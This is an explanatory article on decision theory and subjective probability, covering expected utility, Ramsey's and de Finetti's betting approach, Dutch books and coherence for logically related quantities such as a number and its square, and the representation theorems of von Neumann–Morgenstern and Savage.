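# Expected utility and beliefs about logically related quantities: when preferences and probabilities can conflict

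## What it means for uncertain quantities to be logically related

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires relate to each other and to its choices. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. According to the orthodox theory, an agent facing uncertainty should prefer the option with the greatest expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. This account of rationality is deliberately limited to whether an agent's attitudes are consistent with one another, and leaves open what is worth wanting and what the evidence supports.

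Many of the quantities an agent is uncertain about are logically related, meaning that logic or mathematics rules out some combinations of the values each could take on its own. A "quantity" here is anything with a definite but unknown numerical value. For example, someone who does not know a number may not know its square either, but learning the number settles the square. Similarly, someone who doubts two claims has reason to doubt their conjunction, which cannot be true if either claim is false. An agent can have both preferences among bets on such quantities and probabilities for their values. The question of whether the two can conflict goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who in the 1920s and 1930s connected a person's probabilities with the bets that person would accept.

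### Preference, utility and probability

An agent weakly prefers B to A when it finds B at least as desirable as A. It strictly prefers B to A when it weakly prefers B to A but not A to B, and it is indifferent between them when it weakly prefers each to the other. The agent's preference ordering consists of all these comparisons over a set of options. The ordering is complete if, for any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. It is transitive if, whenever the agent weakly prefers B to A and C to B, the agent also weakly prefers C to A.

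Both conditions can be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a hard case for completeness, which requires an agent to be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. The usual argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can be exploited. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts with C. They would pay a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A and a third to swap A for C, and would then have C again and three pence less. Wolfgang Schwarz objects in *Why MEU?*, a textbook chapter on the rule of maximising expected utility, that a person who sees the whole series coming will stop after the first swap. But a rearranged series of offers exploits even this person, who ends up with A minus a penny when they could have had A for nothing.

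A utility function assigns higher numbers to better options. When there are finitely many options, such a function exists if and only if the preference ordering is complete and transitive. The numbers represent only the order of the options, which is not enough to compare averages. Suppose one pair of outcomes has utilities 2 and 4, another has utilities 0 and 5, and the two outcomes in each pair are equally likely. The averages are 3 and 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order but raises the second pair's average to 5, above the first pair's 3.

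So expected utility needs a scale on which the gaps mean something. Schwarz, in the chapter *Preference*, compares it to a temperature scale, where people choose the zero and the unit by convention and every other reading then follows. Lotteries supply the readings. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, treated as something one can choose. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1. Offer them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and vary the odds until they are indifferent. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, the utility of Bangkok is

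1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 instead, Bangkok comes out at 4, which is still three quarters of the way up.

Most real choices do not come with the odds attached. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit has weather statistics at best, and must judge for herself how far they apply to that day. To cover such cases, theorists describe an option as an act, a function that assigns an outcome to each state of the world, and let the agent supply the probabilities of the states. These are numbers from 0 to 1 that sum to 1 and measure how confident the agent is in each state. If f is the act, P the agent's probabilities and u its utilities, then the expected utility of f is

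EU(f) = P(s₁)·u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)·u(f(s₂)) + … + P(sₙ)·u(f(sₙ)),

where s₁ to sₙ are the states and f(s₁) is the outcome of the act in the first of them.

### Impossible combinations and unlikely ones

De Finetti strictly separated what is possible from what is probable. In *Prevision and Probability*, a chapter of his *Theory of Probability*, he assigned questions of possibility to ordinary logic, "the logic of certainty", and questions of probability to a "logic of uncertainty".

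In *What Is Probability?*, a summary of de Finetti's book on the blog Entropic Thoughts, the writer estimates that 15% of the coffee drinkers they know take neither milk nor sugar, 72% take only milk, 3% take only sugar and 10% take both. Taking milk and taking sugar are logically independent because all four combinations are possible. Under these estimates they are still statistically dependent, since 82% of the whole group take milk but only 77% of those who take sugar do. On reflection, the writer thinks that, contrary to these figures, learning someone takes sugar should make milk more likely. Rethinking the probabilities can change a statistical dependence like this one, but it cannot change a logical relation, such as the impossibility of taking milk while taking neither milk nor sugar.

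The standard test for statistical independence is the product rule, which counts two events as independent if the probability of both equals the product of their separate probabilities. Logically related events can pass this test when some probabilities are zero. Coletti and Scozzafava (1998), in *Null Events and Stochastical Independence*, imagine a coin that could come to rest leaning against a wall, in which case someone tosses it again. Suppose "heads straight away" has probability 1/2 and "leans, then heads" has probability 0. The two cannot both happen, so the probability of both is 0, which equals 1/2 × 0, and the product rule counts them as independent. Coletti and Scozzafava regard this as a defect. They propose a stricter definition under which independent events are always logically independent, but one event can be independent of another without the reverse being true.

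### A number and its square

Let X be an unknown number that is −1, 0 or 1, and let Y be X squared, so Y is 0 or 1. Combining each value of X with each value of Y gives six pairs, but only three are possible: (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The pairs (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) contradict the definition of Y, whatever the agent believes about X.

An event is also an uncertain quantity, worth 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Dickey (2003), in *Convenient Interactive Computing for Coherent Imprecise Prevision Assessments*, calls the set of possible combinations of values the "joint range". His software builds this set directly, without first listing every combination and removing the impossible ones. This can avoid a lot of listing, since ten events have 1,024 combinations, but only ten of these are possible if exactly one event must happen. Dickey thought it an open question how common such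 logical relations are in practice, and cited the early Wittgenstein, for whom each basic fact could hold or fail while all the others stayed the same. A referee of his paper considered the question settled, because some applications clearly have such relations and others do not.

X and Y can be logically related even when their correlation, the most common measure of statistical dependence, is zero. Suppose (X, Y) is (−1, 1) or (1, 1) with probability 1/4 each, and (0, 0) with probability 1/2. If Y is 0, then X must be 0. But the average of X and the average of X times Y are both 0, so the correlation is zero.

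### Three different things about support

The support of a probability distribution over a finite set is the set of elements that have positive probability. Three ideas about support are easy to confuse when quantities are logically related.

A distribution is degenerate if it puts all its probability on one outcome. A distribution is confined to the possible combinations if it gives zero probability to every logically impossible one. A distribution has full support on the possible combinations if it gives each of them a probability above zero. Here are four distributions over the six pairs, with the impossible pairs in the last three columns.

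| Distribution | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degenerate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confined to the possible pairs, without full support on them | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confined to the possible pairs, with full support on them | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full support on all six pairs | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

An agent that knows Y is the square of X must put all its probability on pairs where Y = X², but it need not be certain of anything else. The agent in the third row, for example, is sure of the relation and has ruled out no value of X. A degenerate distribution need not respect the relation. One that puts all its probability on (1, 0) violates it, yet is as degenerate as the one in the first row.

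Some of the confusion comes from the word "degenerate", which has a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, which is the one that matters for choice, a distribution is degenerate when the agent is certain of a single outcome. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Degenerate distribution* applies the term more widely, to any distribution whose support lies in a flat space of lower dimension than the space around it, such as a line in a plane. If Y were twice X, the three possible pairs would lie on a line, and every distribution over them would be degenerate in the wide sense, even one that gives all three positive probability. Since Y is the square of X, the pairs form a triangle, and the distribution in the third row is not degenerate in either sense.

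An agent that is certain that Y is the square of X cannot have full support on all six pairs. Its certainty gives the three possible pairs a total probability of 1. Since all six probabilities also sum to 1 and none is negative, each of the other three pairs must have probability 0. Conversely, an agent that gives (0, 1) any probability above zero gives the statement "Y is the square of X" a probability below 1. A rule such as "never give anything probability zero" therefore has no definite meaning until someone names the set it applies to. An agent can follow the rule on the three possible pairs, but it cannot follow it on all six and also be certain of the relation.

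### Any probabilities and any utilities will do

The three possible pairs can serve as the states of the world, with any probabilities that sum to 1. Each option yields some outcome at each pair, and the outcomes can have any utilities. Ranking the options by expected utility always produces a complete and transitive ranking.

With three pairs, the formula is a sum of three finite terms, so it assigns each option one real number. Of any two real numbers, one is at least as great as the other, and "at least as great as" is transitive. The ranking of the options is therefore complete and transitive too.

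Suppose an agent with the probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 from the third row can choose to receive X, Y, or 0.4 for certain, all in units of utility. X has expected utility −1/4 + 0 + 1/4 = 0 and Y has 1/4 + 0 + 1/4 = 1/2, so the agent ranks Y first, the sure 0.4 second and X last. If all the probability is on (1, 1) instead, X and Y both have expected utility 1 and tie for first, ahead of the sure 0.4. This ordering is different but equally consistent. The tie may seem odd, since Y is never less than X and is greater at (−1, 1). What theorists call strict coherence concerns whether a rational agent may be indifferent in such a case.

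The result also holds if the utilities belong to the pairs themselves and the options are lotteries over them, even when the arithmetic rules out the pair the agent would most like. Suppose the utility of a pair is X minus Y, so the agent would like X to be high and Y to be low. Its ideal would be (1, 0), which cannot happen. The pairs that can happen have utilities −2, 0 and 0, and the agent can still rank lotteries over them.

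So the relation matters only at the start, when it cuts the list of states from six to three. An agent that instead gives each of the six pairs a probability of 1/6 still has a complete and transitive ordering. Its mistake is to assign a value of 1/2 to a ticket that pays 1 if Y differs from X squared, which can never happen.

Preferences and probabilities can still conflict in several ways. An agent may price X and Y separately, say at 0.8 and 0.5, even though X is never greater than Y. These prices are incoherent because, as Dickey states the condition, fair prices must be a weighted average of the possible pairs of values. An agent may instead start from judgements about which events are likelier, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such judgements can meet the obvious conditions for consistency even when no probabilities fit them. A theory may also require preferences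 among logically impossible options, as Leonard Savage's 1954 theory does when it includes an act whose outcome in cold weather is "I drink lemonade in hot weather". The value of a payoff may depend on the event that decides it. If lemonade is worth more on a hot day, a bet on the heat with lemonade as the prize reflects the bettor's tastes as well as the probability of heat. Finally, the agent may not know how the quantities are logically related. De Finetti allowed for this kind of ignorance in *Concerning Certainty and Uncertainty*, where he extended his survey of uncertainty to what is true or false by definition.

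## Fair prices for related quantities, 1926–1937

To tell whether a person's preferences conflict with their probabilities, we need to know those probabilities. Ramsey and de Finetti independently proposed using bets to measure them. Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926. De Finetti had a draft of his theory by 1928 and began to publish it in 1930.

### Ramsey's way of measuring belief

The price someone would pay for a ticket worth £1 if it rains tomorrow depends on how likely they think rain is, but also on how badly they need a pound and whether they enjoy gambling. Ramsey's method starts from the person's preferences between gambles, whose prizes can be anything, and works out the utilities and probabilities together. It doesn't require money or known odds.

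The first step is to find a proposition that the person believes to degree 1/2. Let A and B be two prizes, with A the better one, and let p be a proposition. The person compares the gamble "A if p is true, B otherwise" with the gamble "B if p is true, A otherwise". If they are indifferent, the two gambles have equal expected utility:

P(p)·u(A) + (1 − P(p))·u(B) = P(p)·u(B) + (1 − P(p))·u(A).

Collecting terms gives (2P(p) − 1)·(u(A) − u(B)) = 0. Since A is better than B, P(p) must be 1/2.

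This reasoning fails if the value of a prize depends on whether p is true. Suppose p is that a football team wins its match, and the prizes are champagne and a book. To a fan, champagne is worth 4 after a win and 1 after a defeat, while the book is worth 2 either way. Even if the fan thinks a win is as likely as not, getting champagne for a win and the book otherwise has an expected utility of 3, while the reverse arrangement has an expected utility of only 1.5. Ramsey therefore required p to be "ethically neutral", meaning that the agent does not care in itself whether p is true. For most people, the way a coin lands is ethically neutral.

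Such a proposition then serves as a fair coin for measuring utilities. If someone is indifferent between "A if p, D otherwise" and "B if p, C otherwise", the gap in utility between A and B equals the gap between C and D. By comparing enough gaps, Ramsey could build a whole scale, and with the scale he could measure belief in any other proposition q. If the person is indifferent between B for certain and the gamble "A if q, C otherwise", then

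P(q) = (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)).

For example, someone may value a trip to Amsterdam at 0, one to Bangkok at 3/4 and one to Cardiff at 1, and be indifferent between the Bangkok trip and a gamble that gives Cardiff if it rains at home tomorrow and Amsterdam if not. Their degree of belief in rain is then 3/4, as long as rain doesn't change how much they value the trips.

Philosophers have often questioned the notion of ethical neutrality. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott proved a new representation theorem that does not use it. A representation theorem shows that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. Ramsey's method also assumes at least one law of probability. The first equation gives "not p" the probability 1 − P(p), and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, his definition of probability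 depends on this. The measurement therefore cannot independently establish that law.

Ramsey argued that degrees of belief measured this way must obey all the laws of probability if the person's preferences are consistent. Someone who broke the laws would choose differently depending on how the options were worded. He added, almost in passing, that a cunning bettor could arrange a set of bets with such a person and win whatever happened. In *Probability and Partial Belief* (1929), Ramsey dropped the psychological reading of these degrees and treated them as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

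### De Finetti's bookmaker

De Finetti put the cunning bettor at the centre of his theory. In 1931 he admitted that the terms a person sets for a single bet may reflect love or fear of risk more than belief (translated in Maggis, 2023, *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions*). But he thought this would no longer be true of someone who had to work as a bookmaker and accept any bet, in either direction, on the same terms.

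*Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) restates the rule in the general form that de Finetti later gave it. The agent names a price E[X] for a quantity X and must then accept any bet with the gain c·(X − E[X]), where an opponent chooses c. For example, the agent buys two units of X at that price if c is 2 and sells one unit if c is −1. A set of prices is coherent if no combination of such bets makes the agent lose in every possible case. Philosophers call such a losing combination a Dutch book.

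Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*, gives the example of three teams that might win the next World Cup: Brazil, Spain and France. At most one can win, so only four of the eight combinations of these events are possible. Suppose a bookmaker prices tickets that pay 1 on these teams at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Each price is reasonable alone, and the three would be coherent together if the events were logically independent. But here an opponent can sell the bookmaker all three tickets for 1.2 and never pay out more than 1. Vickers (2001), in *Logic, Probability, and Coherence*, draws on a minor theorem of de Finetti's that explains the mistake. The probabilities of several propositions add up to the number of them one expects to be true, so the bookmaker's prices amount to expecting 1.2 winners.

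The rule for adding probabilities follows in the same way. If a ticket on Brazil costs 0.3 and one on Spain costs 0.2, a ticket on "Brazil or Spain" must cost 0.5. If the agent priced it at 0.6, an opponent could sell the agent that ticket, buy the two single tickets for 0.5, and keep the 0.1 difference, because the two single tickets together always pay the same as the combined one. De Finetti concluded in 1931 that all the results of the classical theory of probability follow from his definition of coherence.

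### The coherence theorem

For finitely many quantities with finitely many possible combinations of values, coherence can be described geometrically. Each possible combination is a point whose coordinates are the values of the quantities, and the agent's prices are another point. The prices are coherent exactly when they are a weighted average of the possible combinations, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The weights are then probabilities, and each price is the expected value of its quantity. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull of the points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

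One half of the proof shows that coherent prices cannot lead to a sure loss. Let the possible combinations be v₁ to vₘ, and suppose the prices p are their weighted average, with weights q₁ to qₘ. If an opponent picks the stakes c, the agent's gain in the combination vⱼ is c·(vⱼ − p), the sum of each stake times the difference between the quantity's value and its price. The weighted average of these gains is c·(p − p) = 0. Numbers with a weighted average of 0 cannot all be negative, so the agent does not lose in every case. Hájek stresses in *Dutch Book Arguments* that the argument for coherence needs this half too, because if coherent prices were also open to sure losses, the losses would be no reason to be coherent.

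The other half rests on de Finetti's insight, which *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (2018) develops, that an agent is open to a sure loss when a flat surface separates the prices from the possible combinations. The surface is a line for two quantities, a plane for three, and a "hyperplane" in general. Suppose p lies outside the convex hull. Let z be the point of the hull nearest to p, and let the stakes be c = p − z. No possible combination v can make c·(v − z) positive, because then a small step from z towards v would stay inside the hull and come closer to p. So

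c·(v − p) = c·(v − z) − c·(p − z) ≤ −|p − z|²,

where |p − z| is the distance between the prices and the hull. Whatever happens, the agent loses at least the square of that distance. The separating surface runs halfway between z and p, at right angles to the line that joins them.

When a quantity has infinitely many possible values, a price can be coherent even though it guarantees the seller a loss. Maggis considers a quantity that can take any value above 0, up to and including 1, and prices it at 0. The seller is certain to lose something, but the loss can be arbitrarily small. Under de Finetti's definition, a price is incoherent only if it guarantees a loss of at least some fixed positive amount, so this price is coherent.

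In the 1970s, finance theorists found nearly the same result for market prices. Prices allow no riskless profit exactly when they are expected values under some probability distribution. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) presents the two results as a single theorem, using a stricter condition that also excludes combinations of bets that can win but cannot lose.

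### Pricing a number and its square

Let X again be −1, 0 or 1, and let Y be its square. Suppose the agent's prices are 0.6 for X and 0.5 for Y. Each price is reasonable on its own, since X lies between −1 and 1 and Y lies between 0 and 1. But an opponent can make the agent buy X for 0.6 and sell Y for 0.5. The agent then pays a net 0.1 and receives X − Y, which is 0 if X is 0 or 1, and −2 if X is −1. The agent therefore loses either 0.1 or 2.1.

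The possible pairs (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) are the corners of a triangle, and the coherent prices are the points of the triangle. If the pairs have the probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, in that order, then

E[X] = q₃ − q₁ and E[Y] = q₁ + q₃.

Since no probability is negative and the three sum to 1, it follows that

|E[X]| ≤ E[Y] ≤ 1.

Conversely, any two prices within these limits come from the probabilities q₁ = (E[Y] − E[X])/2, q₂ = 1 − E[Y] and q₃ = (E[Y] + E[X])/2. The prices E[X] = 0.6 and E[Y] = 0.5 would require q₁ = −0.05, which cannot be a probability.

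The method in the proof leads to the same Dutch book. The point in the triangle nearest to (0.6, 0.5) is (0.55, 0.55), so the stakes are 0.05 on X and −0.05 on Y, which means buying X and selling the same amount of Y. The smallest loss is 0.005, the square of the distance. With stakes twenty times as large, it is 0.1.

### What some prices imply about others

If an agent has coherent prices for some quantities, the coherent prices for any further quantity form an interval that includes its endpoints. De Finetti called this result the fundamental theorem of probability. The interval can be a single number, but coherence rarely determines a price exactly.

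Suppose the agent has priced Y at 0.5 and now wants to price X. The coherent prices for X range from the smallest to the largest value of q₃ − q₁ when q₁ + q₃ = 0.5, q₂ = 0.5 and no probability is negative. The smallest value is −0.5, when q₁ = 0.5 and q₃ = 0, and the largest is 0.5, when q₁ = 0 and q₃ = 0.5. Finding the extremes of a weighted sum under linear constraints like these is called linear programming, and computers can do it efficiently with standard methods.

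Maggis also gives a way to find the interval from the bets themselves. The upper end is the price of the cheapest combination of already priced quantities that always pays at least as much as the new one, and the lower end is the price of the most expensive combination that never pays more. Here X never exceeds Y, so its price cannot exceed Y's price of 0.5. X is also never below −Y, so its price cannot be below −0.5. If the agent then prices X at 0.1, the probability that X is 1 must be 0.3, and the other probabilities are fixed too.

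The interval for a probability can remain wide even after many judgements. Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig, in *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments*, imagine a tournament in which three football teams play each other once, and someone assigns a probability to each of the 27 possible sets of results. The probability that one particular team wins the tournament can be anything from 0.325 to 0.53, because some sets of results leave teams level on points, and goals or a random draw then decide the winner.

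As Walley and colleagues recount, the mathematician George Boole formulated a version of the problem in 1854. He saw that given probabilities usually determine only upper and lower bounds for a new one. For example, if two logically independent events have probabilities 0.3 and 0.4, the probability that at least one happens lies between 0.4 and 0.7. Boole found such bounds by writing equations and inequalities for the unknown probabilities of the basic cases and eliminating the unknowns one by one. De Finetti solved the problem for unconditional probabilities, and later writers, including the logician Theodore Hailperin, stated the solution explicitly as a linear program.

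Lad, Dickey and Rahman (1990), in *The fundamental theorem of prevision*, extended the theorem from events to other quantities. They also let the agent start from bounds or orderings instead of exact prices, and included bounds on conditional probabilities. Dickey based his software on this work and demonstrated it with made-up figures for a tuberculosis test. Suppose a doctor thinks that between 0.005% and 0.01% of people have the disease, that the test detects every case, and that between 5% and 10% of healthy people test positive. The program calculates that someone who tests positive has a 0.05% to 0.2% chance of having the disease. If the doctor also puts the overall rate of positive tests at 7%, the range narrows to between 0.07% and 0.14%.

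### The cost of checking coherence

A number and its square have only three possible combinations here, but n sentences that can each be true or false have up to 2ⁿ, which is more than a quadrillion when n is 50. To check whether prices lie in the convex hull, one solves a system of linear equations with one unknown weight for each possible combination, as *Probabilities of conditionals and previsions of iterated conditionals* (2019) sets out. This system soon becomes too large to write down as n grows.

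Computer scientists call this problem probabilistic satisfiability. They take a list of sentences built from basic ones with "and", "or" and "not", attach a probability or a bound to each, and ask whether any distribution over the combinations of truth values fits the whole list. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) points out that, by de Finetti's theorem, this is the same as asking whether the probabilities are coherent.

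The problem is NP-complete, which means that one can check a proposed solution quickly, but a fast method for finding solutions in every case would also give fast methods for many other problems for which none is known. According to *The Complexity of Satisfiability in Non-Iterated and Iterated Probabilistic Logics* (2017), the first proof began by reducing the problem to a linear system. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives the two parts of the argument. First, if a list of probabilities for k sentences is coherent, some solution fits it while giving positive probability to at most k + 1 combinations, which is small enough to check quickly. Second, if every probability on the list is 1, the question becomes whether all the sentences can be true together, which is the original NP-complete problem. If a single constraint may combine several conditional probabilities,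 the problem is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe to be harder.

These results concern the worst case, and many lists are easier. In an example by Walley and colleagues, five logically independent events have 32 combinations, but the six sentences the agent has given probabilities to distinguish only 20 cases. For very long lists, some methods add combinations to the calculation only as needed.

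Still, someone with opinions on many related matters may be incoherent without any practical way to find out. The argument from sure loss does not address this difficulty. Hájek states that the argument concerns an ideal of rationality for logically omniscient agents, who know every logical consequence of what they know. A bettor who has not noticed that Y is the square of X cannot see that the bets at 0.6 and 0.5 must lose, and showing that this bettor is irrational requires a further argument.

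### Do the values of bets add up?

Even someone who knows the relation can avoid the loss by refusing to bet. And if the opponent switched sides on every bet in a Dutch book, the incoherent agent would be sure to win. So incoherent prices must have some fault besides the danger of losing money. The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt, following Ramsey, regard the loss as a vivid sign of that fault, which is valuing the same thing in two different ways. Buying X for 0.6 and selling Y for 0.5 amounts to paying 0.1 for a ticket worth X − Y. The two prices imply that this ticket is worth 0.1, but it can't be, because it never pays more than 0.

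The step from the two prices to a price for the pair requires the assumption that the values of bets add up. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), a post on the blog M-Phi, states this as a separate premise, the "Package Principle", which says that someone who ought to pay one price for one bet and another price for a second ought to pay the sum for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a counterexample in which a man has 4 dollars and needs 2 for the bus. He might risk 2 dollars on either of two bets but refuse to risk 4 on both, because he could end up walking home. Hájek adds that placing one bet can change the prospects of another. A bettor may be confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but if she hates him betting on politics, a bet on Labour makes the bet on her mood less attractive.

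De Finetti proposed keeping the stakes small, so that no bet could cost anyone their bus fare. Ramsey had already noticed that very small stakes can meet with a "reluctance to bother with trifles". A more thorough solution is to pay out in units of utility instead of dollars, so that the payoff already includes the value of having the fare. Hájek objects that theorists usually define utility through a representation theorem, which already shows that an agent with suitable preferences has probabilities, and so may make the bets redundant. The philosopher David Christensen restricted the argument to "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally. He reasoned that if incoherent beliefs are defective in simple agents, the same beliefs are defective in everyone. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the defect might lie in how a simple agent's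 beliefs combine with its preferences, in which case the same beliefs could be harmless in someone else.

These objections weaken the argument as a proof that everyone's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability, but they do much less to justify the prices 0.6 and 0.5. A bettor can avoid the loss by refusing to take the two bets together. Still, no probabilities for the three possible pairs of values give X an expected value of 0.6 and Y an expected value of 0.5, so the prices must reflect something besides the bettor's expectations, such as the need to catch a bus.

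### Must the agent take both sides?

De Finetti also required a single price at which the agent would either buy or sell. Real bettors may want a gap between their buying and selling prices, partly because a seller collects money now and may have to pay later, which can be worth more than the reverse. In 1961 the statistician Cedric Smith proposed that the agent name two prices, buy below the lower one, sell above the higher one, and be free to do nothing in between.

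*Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011) reports that de Finetti and Savage, replying to Smith in 1962, conceded that nobody is really willing to accept all the bets the theory demands. De Finetti and Savage held that the single price belongs to an idealised agent who has thought the matter through, and that a range of prices means only that someone does not yet know their own opinion precisely. They compared this to knowing only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle, which gives only bounds for its area even though the triangle has an exact area.

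They also gave an example in which the gap costs money. A seller offers 100 tickets on an event, priced at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 euros, and another 100 tickets against it at the same prices. Every winning ticket pays 100 euros. One agent has a single price for the event, equivalent to a probability of 0.63, and the other has a lower price of 0.53 and a higher one of 0.73. Each agent considers the tickets one by one and buys those that look acceptable.

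| Agent | Tickets on the event | Tickets against it | Total cost (euros) | Gain if it happens | Gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price | 63 | 37 | 2,719 | 3,581 | 981 |
| Two prices | 53 | 27 | 1,809 | 3,491 | 891 |

The agent with two prices ends up 90 euros worse off than the other agent whatever happens. Vicig and Seidenfeld object that this depends on the short-sighted rule of judging each ticket in isolation. The figures support them, because the agent with two prices passes up twenty tickets that the other agent buys, ten on the event and ten against it. These cost 910 euros and are certain to pay 1,000, so anyone who considered them together would buy them, whatever they thought about the event.

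Allowing separate buying and selling prices makes coherence less demanding, but some sets of prices still guarantee a loss. An agent avoids a sure loss exactly when some probability distribution over the possible combinations of values gives each quantity an expected value between its two prices. For example, an agent who would buy X at 0.4 and sell it at 0.6, and would buy Y at 0.5 and sell it at 0.7, meets this condition because both quantities could have an expected value of 0.5. An agent who would buy X at 0.6 and sell Y at 0.5 fails this condition, whatever their selling price for X or buying price for Y.

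## Deriving probabilities from preferences, 1944–1964

De Finetti inferred a person's probabilities from the prices they would accept for bets. Ramsey started from the more basic notion of preference, but only sketched the proof that his method works. Between 1944 and 1963, three theorems gave this approach a rigorous basis. They differ mainly in whether the agent's options come with known odds. In 1959, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a ranking of bets that passes every simple test of consistency but conflicts with every assignment of probabilities.

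### Lotteries with known odds

In the early twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that numerical utilities meant anything. As *Preference* recounts, these "ordinalists" concluded that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern replied that choices between lotteries reveal more than that order.

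Their agent ranks all lotteries over a fixed set of outcomes. If L and M are lotteries and p is a probability, then pL + (1 − p)M is the lottery that gives L with probability p and M otherwise. Only the overall chance of each outcome matters, so someone who wins a trip to Cardiff if two fair coins both land heads has a 1/4 chance of Cardiff. *Preference* lists this as a separate axiom. The other axioms are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.

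Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent with no view on how Bangkok for certain compares with an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam violates this requirement.

Transitivity rules out circular preferences. In an example from *Preference*, Maurice would choose Rome over the mountains, because the mountains frighten him, and home over Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would choose the mountains over home, because he thinks staying home would be cowardly.

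Continuity requires that if an agent strictly prefers A to B and B to C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B and another is worse. Suppose A is two pounds, B is one pound and C is death. Then two pounds with a small enough risk of death must be better than one pound for certain. People take this kind of risk when they cross a busy road to save a pound.

Independence requires that replacing one part of a lottery with something better improves the lottery. If someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, they must also prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam. If they are indifferent between Cardiff and Bangkok, they must be indifferent between the two coin tosses.

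Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if they rank all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

The proof constructs this function by the method described earlier for holidays. Each outcome corresponds to a degenerate lottery, which yields that outcome for certain, so a ranking of lotteries includes a ranking of outcomes. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. The utility of any outcome in between is its indifference point, the chance of the best outcome at which the agent finds a lottery between the best and worst outcomes exactly as good as the outcome itself. Continuity ensures that this point exists, and independence ensures that there is only one, since it implies that a higher chance of the best outcome is always better.

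The last step replaces every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent. Take the earlier traveller, for whom Bangkok is as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability 0.2, Bangkok with probability 0.4 and Amsterdam with probability 0.4. Independence allows the traveller to exchange Bangkok for its equivalent lottery. The overall chance of Cardiff is then

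0.2 + 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.5,

which is also the expected utility of the original lottery. Since every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of Cardiff, and a higher chance is better, the traveller must rank all lotteries by expected utility.

The scale extends beyond its two fixed points. If the traveller later hears about Dakar and is indifferent between Cardiff for certain and an even chance of Dakar or Amsterdam, then Dakar has utility 2.

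In this theory the probabilities are part of the options, so the agent's only relevant belief is that the stated odds are correct. Suppose the prizes are the three possible pairs for a number X and its square Y: (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). An agent convinced that X is 1 can still rank a lottery between the other two pairs, because that conviction has nothing to do with the lottery's odds. The agent's ranking covers every lottery over the three pairs, including those that give one pair for certain. These preferences cannot conflict with the agent's probabilities for X, because the theory does not use those probabilities.

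### Savage's states, outcomes and acts

Savage's theory, published in 1954, does not assume given odds. It starts with a set of states, which describe the world apart from the agent's preferences, and a set of outcomes, which contain everything the agent cares about (Neth 2023, *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*). An event is a set of states, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. With the three pairs as states, for example, one act yields Cardiff if X is 1 and Amsterdam otherwise. The agent ranks the acts, and Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from this ranking.

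Savage's first axiom is that the ranking of acts is complete and transitive. His second, the sure-thing principle, is that if two acts yield the same outcome in some states, the preference between them must not depend on what that outcome is. Suppose two plans for Saturday both mean going to the cinema if it rains. If it stays dry, one plan leads to a picnic and the other to a museum. Someone who prefers the picnic plan should still prefer it if both plans replace the cinema with the theatre. Expected utility satisfies this principle because the rainy states contribute the same amount to both plans and so cancel when the plans are compared.

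The principle makes it possible to speak of preferences given an event. Someone's preferences given dry weather are their preferences between acts that differ only in the dry states. An event is null if the agent is indifferent between any two acts that differ only in that event's states. For example, if the states are all six combinations of a value of X and a value of Y, someone who is certain that Y is the square of X doesn't care what an act yields at (1, 0), so that state is null. If they are also certain that X is not −1, then (−1, 1) is null too, so the definition doesn't distinguish states that logic rules out from states that logic allows but the agent is certain won't occur.

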